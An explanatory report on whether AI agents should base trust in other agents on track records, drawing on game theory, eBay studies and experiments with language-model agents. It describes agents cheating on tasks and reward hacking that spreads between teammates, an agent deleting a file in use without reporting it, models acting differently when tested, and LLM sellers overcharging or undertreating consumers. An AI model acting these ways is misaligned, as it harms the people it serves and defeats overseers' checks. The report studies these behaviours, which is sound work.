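# Should AI agents base their trust in other agents on track records?

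## What a track record can tell one agent about another

An AI agent is a software system, today usually running on a large language model, that acts for someone with little step-by-step supervision. People and companies use agents to write code, book travel and buy supplies. An agent that cannot do a piece of work itself may hire another agent, often choosing one without human oversight. One obvious basis for that choice is how the candidates behaved in earlier dealings. Human traders have judged each other this way for centuries, and online marketplaces such as eBay turned the practice into scores that any buyer can read. Researchers disagree about how far AI agents should do the same.

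Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent needs duplicates merged, addresses corrected and gaps filled in 200,000 customer entries. Two data-cleaning agents offer to do the work. One has completed 400 jobs for other clients. Of these, 388 went well, 11 came back late or with errors, and in one case the client alleged that the agent had billed for entries it never examined. The other agent appeared last week, has no history and offers a lower price.

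The purchasing agent and whichever cleaner it hires are each other's counterparties. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation (such as the retailer) that runs it and answers for it. The evidence about the 400 jobs is the older cleaner's track record. It might be stored in the purchasing agent's own memory, in a marketplace's database or in a public registry like ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that this standard records feedback on agents and leaves readers to work out what it shows overall. The 11 poor jobs are failures, meaning bad outcomes whatever their cause. The padded bill, if the allegation is true, was a defection, a choice to gain at the counterparty's expense.

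*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, treats reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the hiring agent sets for the task. It also calls trust a degree of belief in the other agent, which the hiring agent can compare with its threshold. Because two readers of the same 400 jobs can form different opinions, this report also separates the track record from reputation. The track record is the evidence, and reputation is the view that others form from it, often published as a score. Trust is one agent's willingness to expose something of value to another in a particular task. The older cleaner's reputation might be good enough for an agent to trust it with a mailing list, but not with a file containing bank details.

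### Prediction and deterrence

A track record can help the purchasing agent predict how the cleaner will behave, by showing what kind of agent the cleaner is. The record can also deter bad behavior, because the cleaner has a reason to behave well if future clients will see what it does now.

Economists distinguish two problems that a reputation can help with. *Seller Reputation*, a 2008 survey by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, illustrates them with a consultant. A client may not know how able the consultant is (hidden information), or may know this but be unable to see whether the consultant is working hard (hidden action). Past results help with the first problem because the client learns about ability, which is a lasting trait. Effort may not depend on any lasting trait. If all consultants were identical, a consultant's reputation would consist of what clients expect him to do, given what he stands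 to lose.

A track record can predict an agent's performance even if it does nothing to deter bad work. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) describes a web service that runs the same program for every request. Results differ between clients only by chance, so earlier feedback gives a statistical estimate of what the next client will get. A data-cleaning agent that follows one fixed procedure on every file is similar. If 12 of its 400 jobs were bad, that would suggest a failure rate of about 3 percent, and the estimate would be just as useful if neither the agent nor its operator knew that anyone was counting.

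A track record can deter careless work without helping anyone predict it. Jurca and Faltings give the example of a barber who can shave well, but care takes time, and the customer in the chair will pay either way. He is careful because a bad report would lose him future business. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* studies the pure form of this situation, in which everybody already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so a record serves only to induce effort.

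How a buyer should respond to a blemish depends on whether the track record is used for prediction or deterrence. For prediction, one disputed bill in 400 jobs should shift the buyer's estimate only slightly. For deterrence, buyers have to penalize a proven defection even if it taught them nothing new about the agent, because a threat that nobody carries out stops working. But the evidence is usually ambiguous. Witkowski (2012), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, gives the example of an honest seller whose parcel is lost in the post, which the buyer cannot tell from cheating.

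Most real cases mix ability, honesty and incentive, and the two functions can then interfere with each other. Tadelis gives an example in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. A buyer pays $15 in advance for an item worth $25 to her, which costs the seller $5 to ship. With probability p the seller is honest and always ships; otherwise he is an opportunist who ships only if it is profitable. In a single sale, the opportunist keeps the money and doesn't ship. The buyer therefore gains $10 or loses $15, and should buy only if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p must be at least 0.6.

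Suppose the buyer may return for a second sale a month later. An opportunist who cheats at once makes $15 and never sells to her again. If he ships the first time, he makes $10 and can then cheat in the second month for another $15. Shipping first makes more sense for him if he values a dollar next month at more than a third of a dollar today. The prospect of a second sale can therefore keep him honest for the first month. But honest and opportunistic sellers then both finish that month with a perfect record, so the buyer can't use the record to tell them apart.

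### When the threat of lost dealings is enough

The usual model of deterrence is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate (clean the data carefully, pay the bill in full) or to defect (skimp, withhold payment). In each cell below, the purchasing agent's payoff comes first.

| | Cleaner cooperates | Cleaner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchaser cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
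| **Purchaser defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two agents meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition changes the sum. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, reads it as the probability that there will be a next round at all, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Suppose both agents follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, compare what an agent earns under each course:

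- Cooperating throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is the better course if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a defector gains in the current round. The denominator is the gap between the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner and the payoff once cooperation has broken down. If the threshold of 0.5 is read as the probability of another round, the agents must expect at least two rounds on average, counting the present one. They must expect more rounds when the gain from cheating is larger. If the payoff from cheating a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 7/9, or four and a half expected rounds. The punishment is credible because, once both sides expect defection, neither can do better by cooperating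 alone.

None of this requires the same two agents to keep meeting. The retailer may need its data cleaned only once, but as Tadelis points out, the threat still holds if the seller understands that all future buyers will learn what he did. A shared track record lets them learn it. The threat is weaker if the record misses some defections. If later partners hear of a defection with probability q, and otherwise carry on as before, the same arithmetic gives a threshold for δ of 1/(1 + q). If half of all defections go unnoticed, δ must be at least two-thirds.

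Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium however long the future is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts opening-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent among people playing their first repeated game. By the fifteenth game, when people have learned to take future rounds into account, the same change lifts it from 20 to 81 percent. People also cooperated less when the loss from trusting a defector was larger, even though the threshold does not depend on the payoff from cooperating with a defector (the 0 in the table).

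### Three positions on using records

Some researchers want agents to weigh track records heavily. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agent systems keep no memory of past performance, which leaves them open to exploitation. Another argument for using records is cost. Jurca and Faltings note that having a trusted third party oversee every transaction is expensive and creates a bottleneck. A purchasing agent with good reason to trust its cleaner can spend less on monitoring it, and a good reputation is an asset that the cleaner would put at risk by cheating.

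The opposite view is that agents should ignore records and rely on verification, escrow (a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work) and liability for losses. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, or meaningfully jail or fine it, so trust must rest on cryptographic proof of who signed a message and whether the task was done as specified. This seems right about the software but less so about its operator, who can lose customers and be sued. Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, compare online reputation with litigation as two ways of securing good conduct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, objects on more practical grounds that having to establish a reputation often favours incumbents, and that reputation responds slowly when harm is hard to trace, as when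 an agent leaks private data.

Verification might not catch the leak either, because proof that the cleaning program ran correctly does not by itself show that no copy of the customer file went elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues accept "trustless" delegation where results are easy to check, as with formally verified code, but think that open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or resource-intensive oversight. Data cleaning falls somewhere between, because a script can confirm that every postcode exists, but confirming that each merged pair of entries belonged to one customer could take as much work as the cleaning itself.

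That leaves room for a third position, which is to use records within limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, with caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents that have earned little trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong in which reputation is one of six bases for trust between agents. Others include proof, constraint and stake (a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats). Human sellers already do something similar. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) examines eBay sellers who could grade their own goods, pay for a third party's grade or offer none. Sellers with high reputations tended to grade cheap items themselves, while those with low reputations tended to pay for outside certification of valuable ones. Even sellers with good reputations turned to certification once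 an item was valuable enough, though that threshold rose with their reputation.

### What people, borrowers and trained agents can show

Much of the evidence on these positions comes from settings without AI agents. Online marketplaces provide the most, with real money at stake and years of ratings to study. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether buyers pay more for a good record and whether sellers behave better to protect one. This evidence is a weaker guide to agents that transact very quickly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents transacting too fast for direct human oversight. Such an agent could cheat many counterparties before the first bad rating appeared.

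Credit files are the better guide to how long an old failure keeps predicting new ones, because lenders can see whether a borrower repaid and many countries require credit bureaus to delete defaults after some years. But a borrower is one legally identified person who changes slowly and may have defaulted because of illness or a lost job, whereas an operator can replace the model inside an agent overnight and keep the agent's name.

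In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several agents together, each by trial and error on its own reward. They can compare what the agents learn with and without a reputation system. Such agents can learn strategies that nobody programmed. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites pricing algorithms that learned to collude. But these agents learn from punishment over very many rounds, while a language-model agent at work usually keeps the same trained parameters from one job to the next. Losing a contract therefore changes its behavior only if the loss enters its memory or prompts its operator to act.

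The closest evidence comes from tests on language models themselves. Affonso had 25 of them play a set of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models knew how many rounds there would be. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Models from the same developer also differed. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, so one version's track record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

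In some of the games in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, so δ was 0.25, well under the 0.5 that the payoffs above require for cooperation. Gemini defected unconditionally, as the theory predicts, while OpenAI's model cooperated unconditionally. The threat of losing future dealings evidently influences some models but not others, at least when the stakes are points in a text game rather than an operator's income.

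## Deciding whether a record is worth consulting

The purchasing agent first has to decide whether to use the older cleaner's history at all. It could instead rely on a guarantee, meaning any arrangement that compensates it if the work turns out badly, or it could use both. Software can read 400 job reports in seconds, so the larger cost of relying on records is that sellers with good ones usually charge more.

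Suppose the older cleaner charges $150 more than the newcomer, and a failed job would cost the retailer $5,000. The older cleaner's record suggests a failure rate of 3 percent. If new cleaners fail 8 percent of the time, hiring the older one saves the retailer an expected 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, so the extra $150 is worth paying. If a failure would cost $3,000, the two offers would be equally good, and if it would cost less than that, the agent should take the cheaper one.

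### What buyers pay for a good record

The best evidence on what people pay for a record comes from eBay. Comparing different sellers' prices would mislead, because sellers with long records also tend to write better listings, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer in vintage postcards sell under several names. He had positive ratings from more than 2,000 people and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same description, minimum price and service.

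The analysis excludes two pairs because the dealer had entered different starting prices. In the other 198, the established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new names sold 56 percent. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is barely statistically significant. Some of the premium may also reflect bidders' own experience with the seller rather than his public score, since people who had dealt with him before made up 24 percent of bidders on lots listed under the established name and 11 percent on the others.

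The researchers then tested whether a few bad ratings would hurt a new seller. Using accounts of their own, they bought lots from three of the new names and left each of them one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods did not match the description. The dealer listed 35 more matched pairs. The names with a negative rating sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and prices did not favor the clean names either. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the buyers seem to have ignored something useful. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish drew a neutral or negative rating in 0.71 percent of their sales, while similar sellers with one blemish drew one in 2.5 percent. (Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one blemish made no detectable difference.)

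Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the bad ratings. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see more. Cabral and Hortacsu provide some support in an early version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), where the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. An AI agent can read every entry, so it could in principle use evidence that these buyers missed.

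Cabral and Hortacsu also followed individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

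Sellers may take care while they have a clean record to protect, relax once they have lost it, and stop trying when they are about to quit. But an illness or an unreliable supplier could also cause bad ratings, falling sales and an early exit, without any change in the seller's intentions. Under either explanation, a good record is a weaker guide to how an agent will behave when its operator is about to shut it down.

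Records may also help buyers who ignore them, by changing which sellers stay in the market. *Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi, 2019) estimates that low-quality sellers would have a larger market share without eBay's reputation system.

### What a guarantee adds

A guarantee reduces what a good record is worth to the buyer. If the marketplace refunded $3,000 of the retailer's $5,000 loss, only $2,000 would remain at risk. The older cleaner's lower failure rate would then save the retailer $100, less than the extra $150 it charges.

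eBay gave badges to reputable sellers and later added a buyer protection program. *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) found that buyers then paid a smaller premium for the badge. Sellers' quality also rose, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The study estimates that buyer protection increased total welfare by 2.9 percent, so the program did more than substitute for the badge.

In *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, Che, Katayama and colleagues found the same kind of substitution in eBay's car auctions. Buyers paid more for a car with a warranty, but the difference shrank as the seller's reputation grew. For professional dealers, who gained less from offering a warranty, this substitution was not statistically significant.

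A guarantee can make sellers behave worse if somebody else pays for it. Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace modeled on eBay, began reimbursing cheated buyers in October 2001. It paid up to 3,000 yuan per purchase, and 98 percent of sales were below that limit. In September 2002 it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) used these changes to compare sales with more and less protection. Where protection was more generous, sellers received positive ratings less often and official warnings for cheating more often, and product categories had fewer listings and sellers.

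Their explanation is that protected buyers will pay higher prices, which attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones. In their model, an unscrupulous seller cheats if delivering good quality would cost him more than τA, where τ is the probability that the buyer complains and A is the penalty. That condition does not include the buyer's refund. On Eachnet, the penalty was a warning with no fine, and traders had to leave only after three warnings. A designer of an agent marketplace could avoid this problem by making the agent's operator bear the loss, for instance through a stake. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that stakes reduced deception by language-model sellers.

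### Three ways to cheat a customer who cannot judge the work

An eBay buyer can usually see whether the postcards match their description, but the retailer will find data cleaning harder to judge. It resembles what economists call a credence good, where the customer can see the result but not whether the seller provided the service that was needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses the example of car repair. A mechanic can do too little, so that the car still doesn't run (undertreatment), replace parts that worked (overtreatment), or charge for a filter he never fitted (overcharging).

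A data cleaner has the same opportunities. It might run a quick postcode lookup on entries that needed proper research, or do expensive research on entries that a lookup would have fixed. It could also overcharge by billing for entries it never examined, as one client alleges the older cleaner did.

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers in a laboratory market for such services. The researchers varied whether sellers had to solve the buyer's problem (liability), whether they had to charge for the treatment they actually gave (verifiability), whether buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among several sellers. Liability had by far the largest effect on efficiency. Verifiability had at most a minor effect, and letting sellers build a reputation had little influence.

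Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides. Each market had four experts and four consumers. In every round, a consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability. Solving it was worth $10 to the consumer, who could instead stay out of the market and collect $1.60. Experts could provide a cheap treatment, which cost them $2 and solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost them $6 and solved both kinds.

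The experts first posted a price for each treatment. They then learned what each consumer needed and decided which treatment to give and which price to charge. Consumers saw only the posted prices before choosing an expert or staying out. Unless a rule prevented it, an expert made the most from a customer by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Consumers learned their own payoffs afterwards, so they could tell when an expert had left their problem unsolved, but not when they had paid too much to have a small problem solved.

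In Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, consumers usually stayed out unless experts were liable for solving the consumer's problem. Under liability every consumer took part, although many experts still overcharged. Because liability had already solved the main problem, the researchers left it out of the longer markets. These ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition. In half of the conditions the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a consumer could recognize an expert it had used before, while in the other half the labels changed at random each round.

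### Why recognizable experts went on cheating

The researchers also gave some experts no goal and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximize the two sides' joint payoff. The table shows how often experts cheated consumers when no rule prevented it. The first row gives Dulleck and colleagues' results for people. Undertreatment rates cover only big problems.

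| Experts | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, recognizable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Human experts cheated less when consumers could recognize them, although the efficiency of their markets hardly changed. GPT-5.1's response was small and inconsistent. When consumers could recognize them, GPT-5.1 experts without a goal undertreated somewhat less often but overcharged more of the consumers they served. (Overcharging fell by about two percentage points if the count includes what unhired experts planned to do.) Experts pursuing the joint payoff also undertreated less, but they overtreated 32 percent of small problems,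 compared with 9 percent when consumers could not recognize them.

Part of the explanation is that consumers looked mainly at prices. Once prices had fallen far enough, most of them entered the market and kept hiring experts that cheated them. The evidence was easy to read, because the fairness-minded experts left almost no problems unsolved, while an expert that gives everybody the cheap treatment leaves about half of its customers with an unsolved problem. Such an expert has only a one-in-eight chance of getting through three visits from the same consumer without being found out.

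But a consumer that noticed the cheating had no better expert to switch to, because all four experts in a market ran on the same model with the same instruction. The experiment therefore tested whether records deter cheating, but did little to test whether they help consumers predict which experts will cheat. If a market mixed selfish experts that undertreated every big problem with fair-minded ones that undertreated one in fifty, even a short record would help consumers tell them apart.

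The income figures are less informative than the fraud rates because luck had a large effect on them. When experts were told to maximize their own payoff, the four consumers' combined earnings over 16 rounds were $160 in the anonymous markets and $55 in the markets where experts were recognizable. Consumers could have made $102 by staying out. The average prices and earnings imply that experts solved about 69 percent of their customers' problems in the anonymous markets and about 48 percent in the others. Since these experts gave every customer the cheap treatment, the difference must come mostly from how many customers happened to have small problems. Similar luck accounts for much of the apparent benefit of recognizability when experts had no goal, where consumers earned $103 in the anonymous markets and $184 in the others.

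Telling experts in one sentence to care about fairness or the joint payoff almost eliminated undertreatment, whether or not consumers could recognize them. Recognizability had a far smaller effect. But a hiring agent can't count on its counterparty having such an instruction, because it doesn't normally see the counterparty's instructions and the counterparty's operator may have a financial reason to choose different ones. In the unregulated markets, experts told to pursue the joint payoff lost about $1 each per round. Experts told to care about fairness broke even when anonymous and made 93 cents when recognizable, compared with $2.17 for recognizable experts given no goal.

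The markets also differed from the human ones in ways that affect how records build up. Experts who had any customers served an average of 2.5 to 4 per round, compared with about 1.6 in the human markets. Prices were mostly lower too, except among the fair-minded experts. If buyers crowd around the cheapest seller like this, the other sellers have little chance to earn a record. Verifiability also did not help as it had with people. When human sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave, undertreatment was 53 percent if they were anonymous and 36 percent if they were recognizable. GPT-5.1 experts with a selfish goal or none undertreated at least 97 percent of big problems whether or not they were recognizable.

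Two features of the design made it hard for reputation to work. The first was that everyone knew the market would end after round 16. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, so consumers should expect fraud in that round whatever the expert did before. That removes the expert's reason to behave well in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. On standard assumptions, then, it should make no difference whether consumers can recognize experts. Real agents don't always follow this logic. Affonso's Gemini agents often cooperated until close to the known end. But we can't tell from the weak effect in Erlei and Meub how GPT-5.1 would behave if it expected the dealings to continue.

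The other feature was that each consumer saw only its own history. An expert that cheated one customer risked losing that customer, but the other three didn't find out. With a public record, the expert would risk losing all four, though perhaps this would deter cheating less than one might expect. Dulleck and colleagues describe an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran with goods whose quality buyers could judge after purchase. Reputation improved efficiency equally whether buyers knew only their own dealings with a seller or every seller's full history. Buyers' ability to judge the work themselves may therefore matter more than access to other people's judgments.

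### When a record earns its cost

The purchasing agent can ask four questions before it pays extra for the older cleaner's record.

1. Could earlier clients see how the work turned out? Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time, even though nearly all eBay ratings are positive. The older cleaner has 400 jobs. Its clients would soon have noticed returned mail or leftover duplicates, so the record is good evidence about those. They would rarely have noticed a padded bill, and the fact that only one of them complained is weak evidence that the other bills were honest.

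2. Will the cleaner want more work from people who can read the record, whether or not the retailer hires it again? If its operator is about to close the business, the record loses most of its power to deter, though it may still help with prediction.

3. Is this the agent that earned the record, and will it keep its name? The purchasing agent should find out whether the operator has replaced the underlying model since most of the 400 jobs. It also matters how easily an operator can abandon a bad name. Eachnet made this harder by checking a government identity card before it let anyone trade, while an eBay user could register again and start from zero.

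4. Would checking the work cost more than the record does? For the postcodes it would not, because a script can test them. For the merged entries it probably would.

The answers differ between parts of the job, so the agent can use more than one cleaner. It could give the postcode corrections to the cheaper newcomer and hold the payment in escrow until the script has run. For the merging, where mistakes are serious and hard to find, the older cleaner's record is probably worth the extra money. Neither the record nor the escrow does much about padded bills, so the agent should also ask for a log of the entries examined and compare a sample of it with the invoice.

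## Establishing whose record it is

The older cleaner completed all 400 jobs under one name. Suppose its operator moved it to a newer language model after job 340. Most of the record then comes from software that no longer does the work, but the marketplace still shows a single score for all 400 jobs.

An agent's conduct depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and operator. The operator can change any of the first four in minutes without changing the agent's name, or sell the agent to somebody else. The purchasing agent therefore needs to know what has changed since those 400 jobs and how much of the old evidence still applies.

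### When the model changes

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The first four rates below come from Gray Swan's page and the rest from Faisal.

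| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |

A buyer who knew only that an agent ran on a Google model could expect a rate anywhere from 8 to 63 percent. The average for Neon and 3.8 Flash is 35 percent, which is far from either model's actual rate. The developer's name is still somewhat informative, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. It is most useful when nobody has tested the model.

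A buyer also cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is more honest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and attributes the tendency to training methods.

Test results can't fully replace a working record either. With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are large. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent around Claude Opus 5.5's rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Tomašev and colleagues write that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A model that does well on one hazard may also do worse on another. Google's newest models ranked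 behind OpenAI's for cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Once the cleaner's model has changed, its first 340 jobs are weak evidence about whether it will cheat. They are better evidence about how its operator behaves, for example when handling complaints.

### Instructions, memory and the company an agent keeps

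New instructions can change an agent's conduct as much as a new model can. In Erlei and Meub's markets, one sentence about fairness almost eliminated undertreatment. Sentences that look more harmless can have the opposite effect.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a test that expected one wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Making a program return the wrong answer that the test expected, for example, counted as cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

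When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it.

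An honest client could easily write such a sentence. If the purchasing agent tells the cleaner that escrow will release the payment once the postcode script passes, it may encourage the cleaner to satisfy the script without correcting the addresses. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, so the purchasing agent should not tell the cleaner about some of its checks.

Seeing other agents cheat had a larger effect. Each team shared a file that showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the shared file still cheated.

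A cleaner could therefore earn a perfect record among honest teammates and cheat on most of its jobs after joining a different team. Every entry would be accurate, but none would come from the conditions the cleaner now works in.

How long the effect lasts seems to depend on memory. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team file. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A cleaner that starts each client's job in a new session should lose most of what it picked up from the last. If its operator switches to one long-running session, its earlier record becomes a poorer guide to its behavior.

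Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors and one planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the earlier ones because most of the cheating neighbors began cheating during the experiment and were not assigned at random. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

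Some models were much less susceptible. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9 to 86 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so the rates for data cleaning could be very different.

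### Tools, tasks and owners

An agent's tools determine what it can do wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple measures to secure the working environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, and agents still completed as many tasks. A clean record from a secure environment may therefore owe more to the environment than to the agent. If the older cleaner has only worked on copies of its clients' files, it has had no chance to damage the originals. If it then gained write access to the live database, its record would predict the quality of its corrections about as well as before, but would contain no evidence about how it would use that access.

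New tools often bring new kinds of work too. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents bidding to audit financial software. One has done 500 debugging jobs, with a 92 percent success rate in automated tests, and 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. The other has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85 percent of its audits successful. A single score would probably favor the first agent. The paper proposes a separate record for each type of task, and the second agent comes out ahead on audits.

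When an agent is sold, its software stays the same, so at first its record still predicts how well it works. But the operator's incentives can change immediately. The new operator may want to protect the agent's name for years, or may have bought it to overbill trusting clients for a month. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that an agent can either preserve or cash in. They argue that reputation restrains misconduct less when no person or company is accountable for the agent. A marketplace should therefore record changes of ownership as well as changes of software.

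### Many copies, one fault

Because copies of a model share its faults, a buyer might reasonably learn about one agent from the records of others that run on the same model. But the buyer can easily overestimate how much evidence those records provide.

Suppose ten cleaners run on the same model, and each does one job a day for 40 days. One day, a postcode lookup service returns results in an unusual format, and all ten cleaners misread them and spoil their files. They have no other failures, so their combined record is 10 failures in 400 jobs, or 2.5 percent.

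If those failures had been independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1.4 to 4.5 percent. But the cleaners succeeded together on 39 days and failed together on one, so the buyer has in effect seen 40 events, not 400. The interval for 1 failure in 40 runs from about 0.4 to 13 percent. Adding 90 more copies that failed on that same day and no other would multiply the number of jobs by ten but leave this interval unchanged.

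Real copies would share only some failures, because their instructions and files differ, so the correct figure would usually fall between the results of the two calculations. A buyer can roughly judge how much the copies' failures overlap by checking whether they cluster on the same dates or kinds of input. Shared faults also matter when the buyer wants a backup, because a second copy hired to check the first would probably have misread the lookup results too. An agent on a different model might have noticed the problem.

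### How a group's bad name can outlast its members

With pooled records, agents also inherit a reputation they did not earn. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models how this happens among people and why a bad group reputation can persist.

In the model, members continually join and leave a group. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. Buyers give each member either a valuable job or a safer, less valuable one. They have only imperfect information about an individual's past, so they also rely on what they know about the group.

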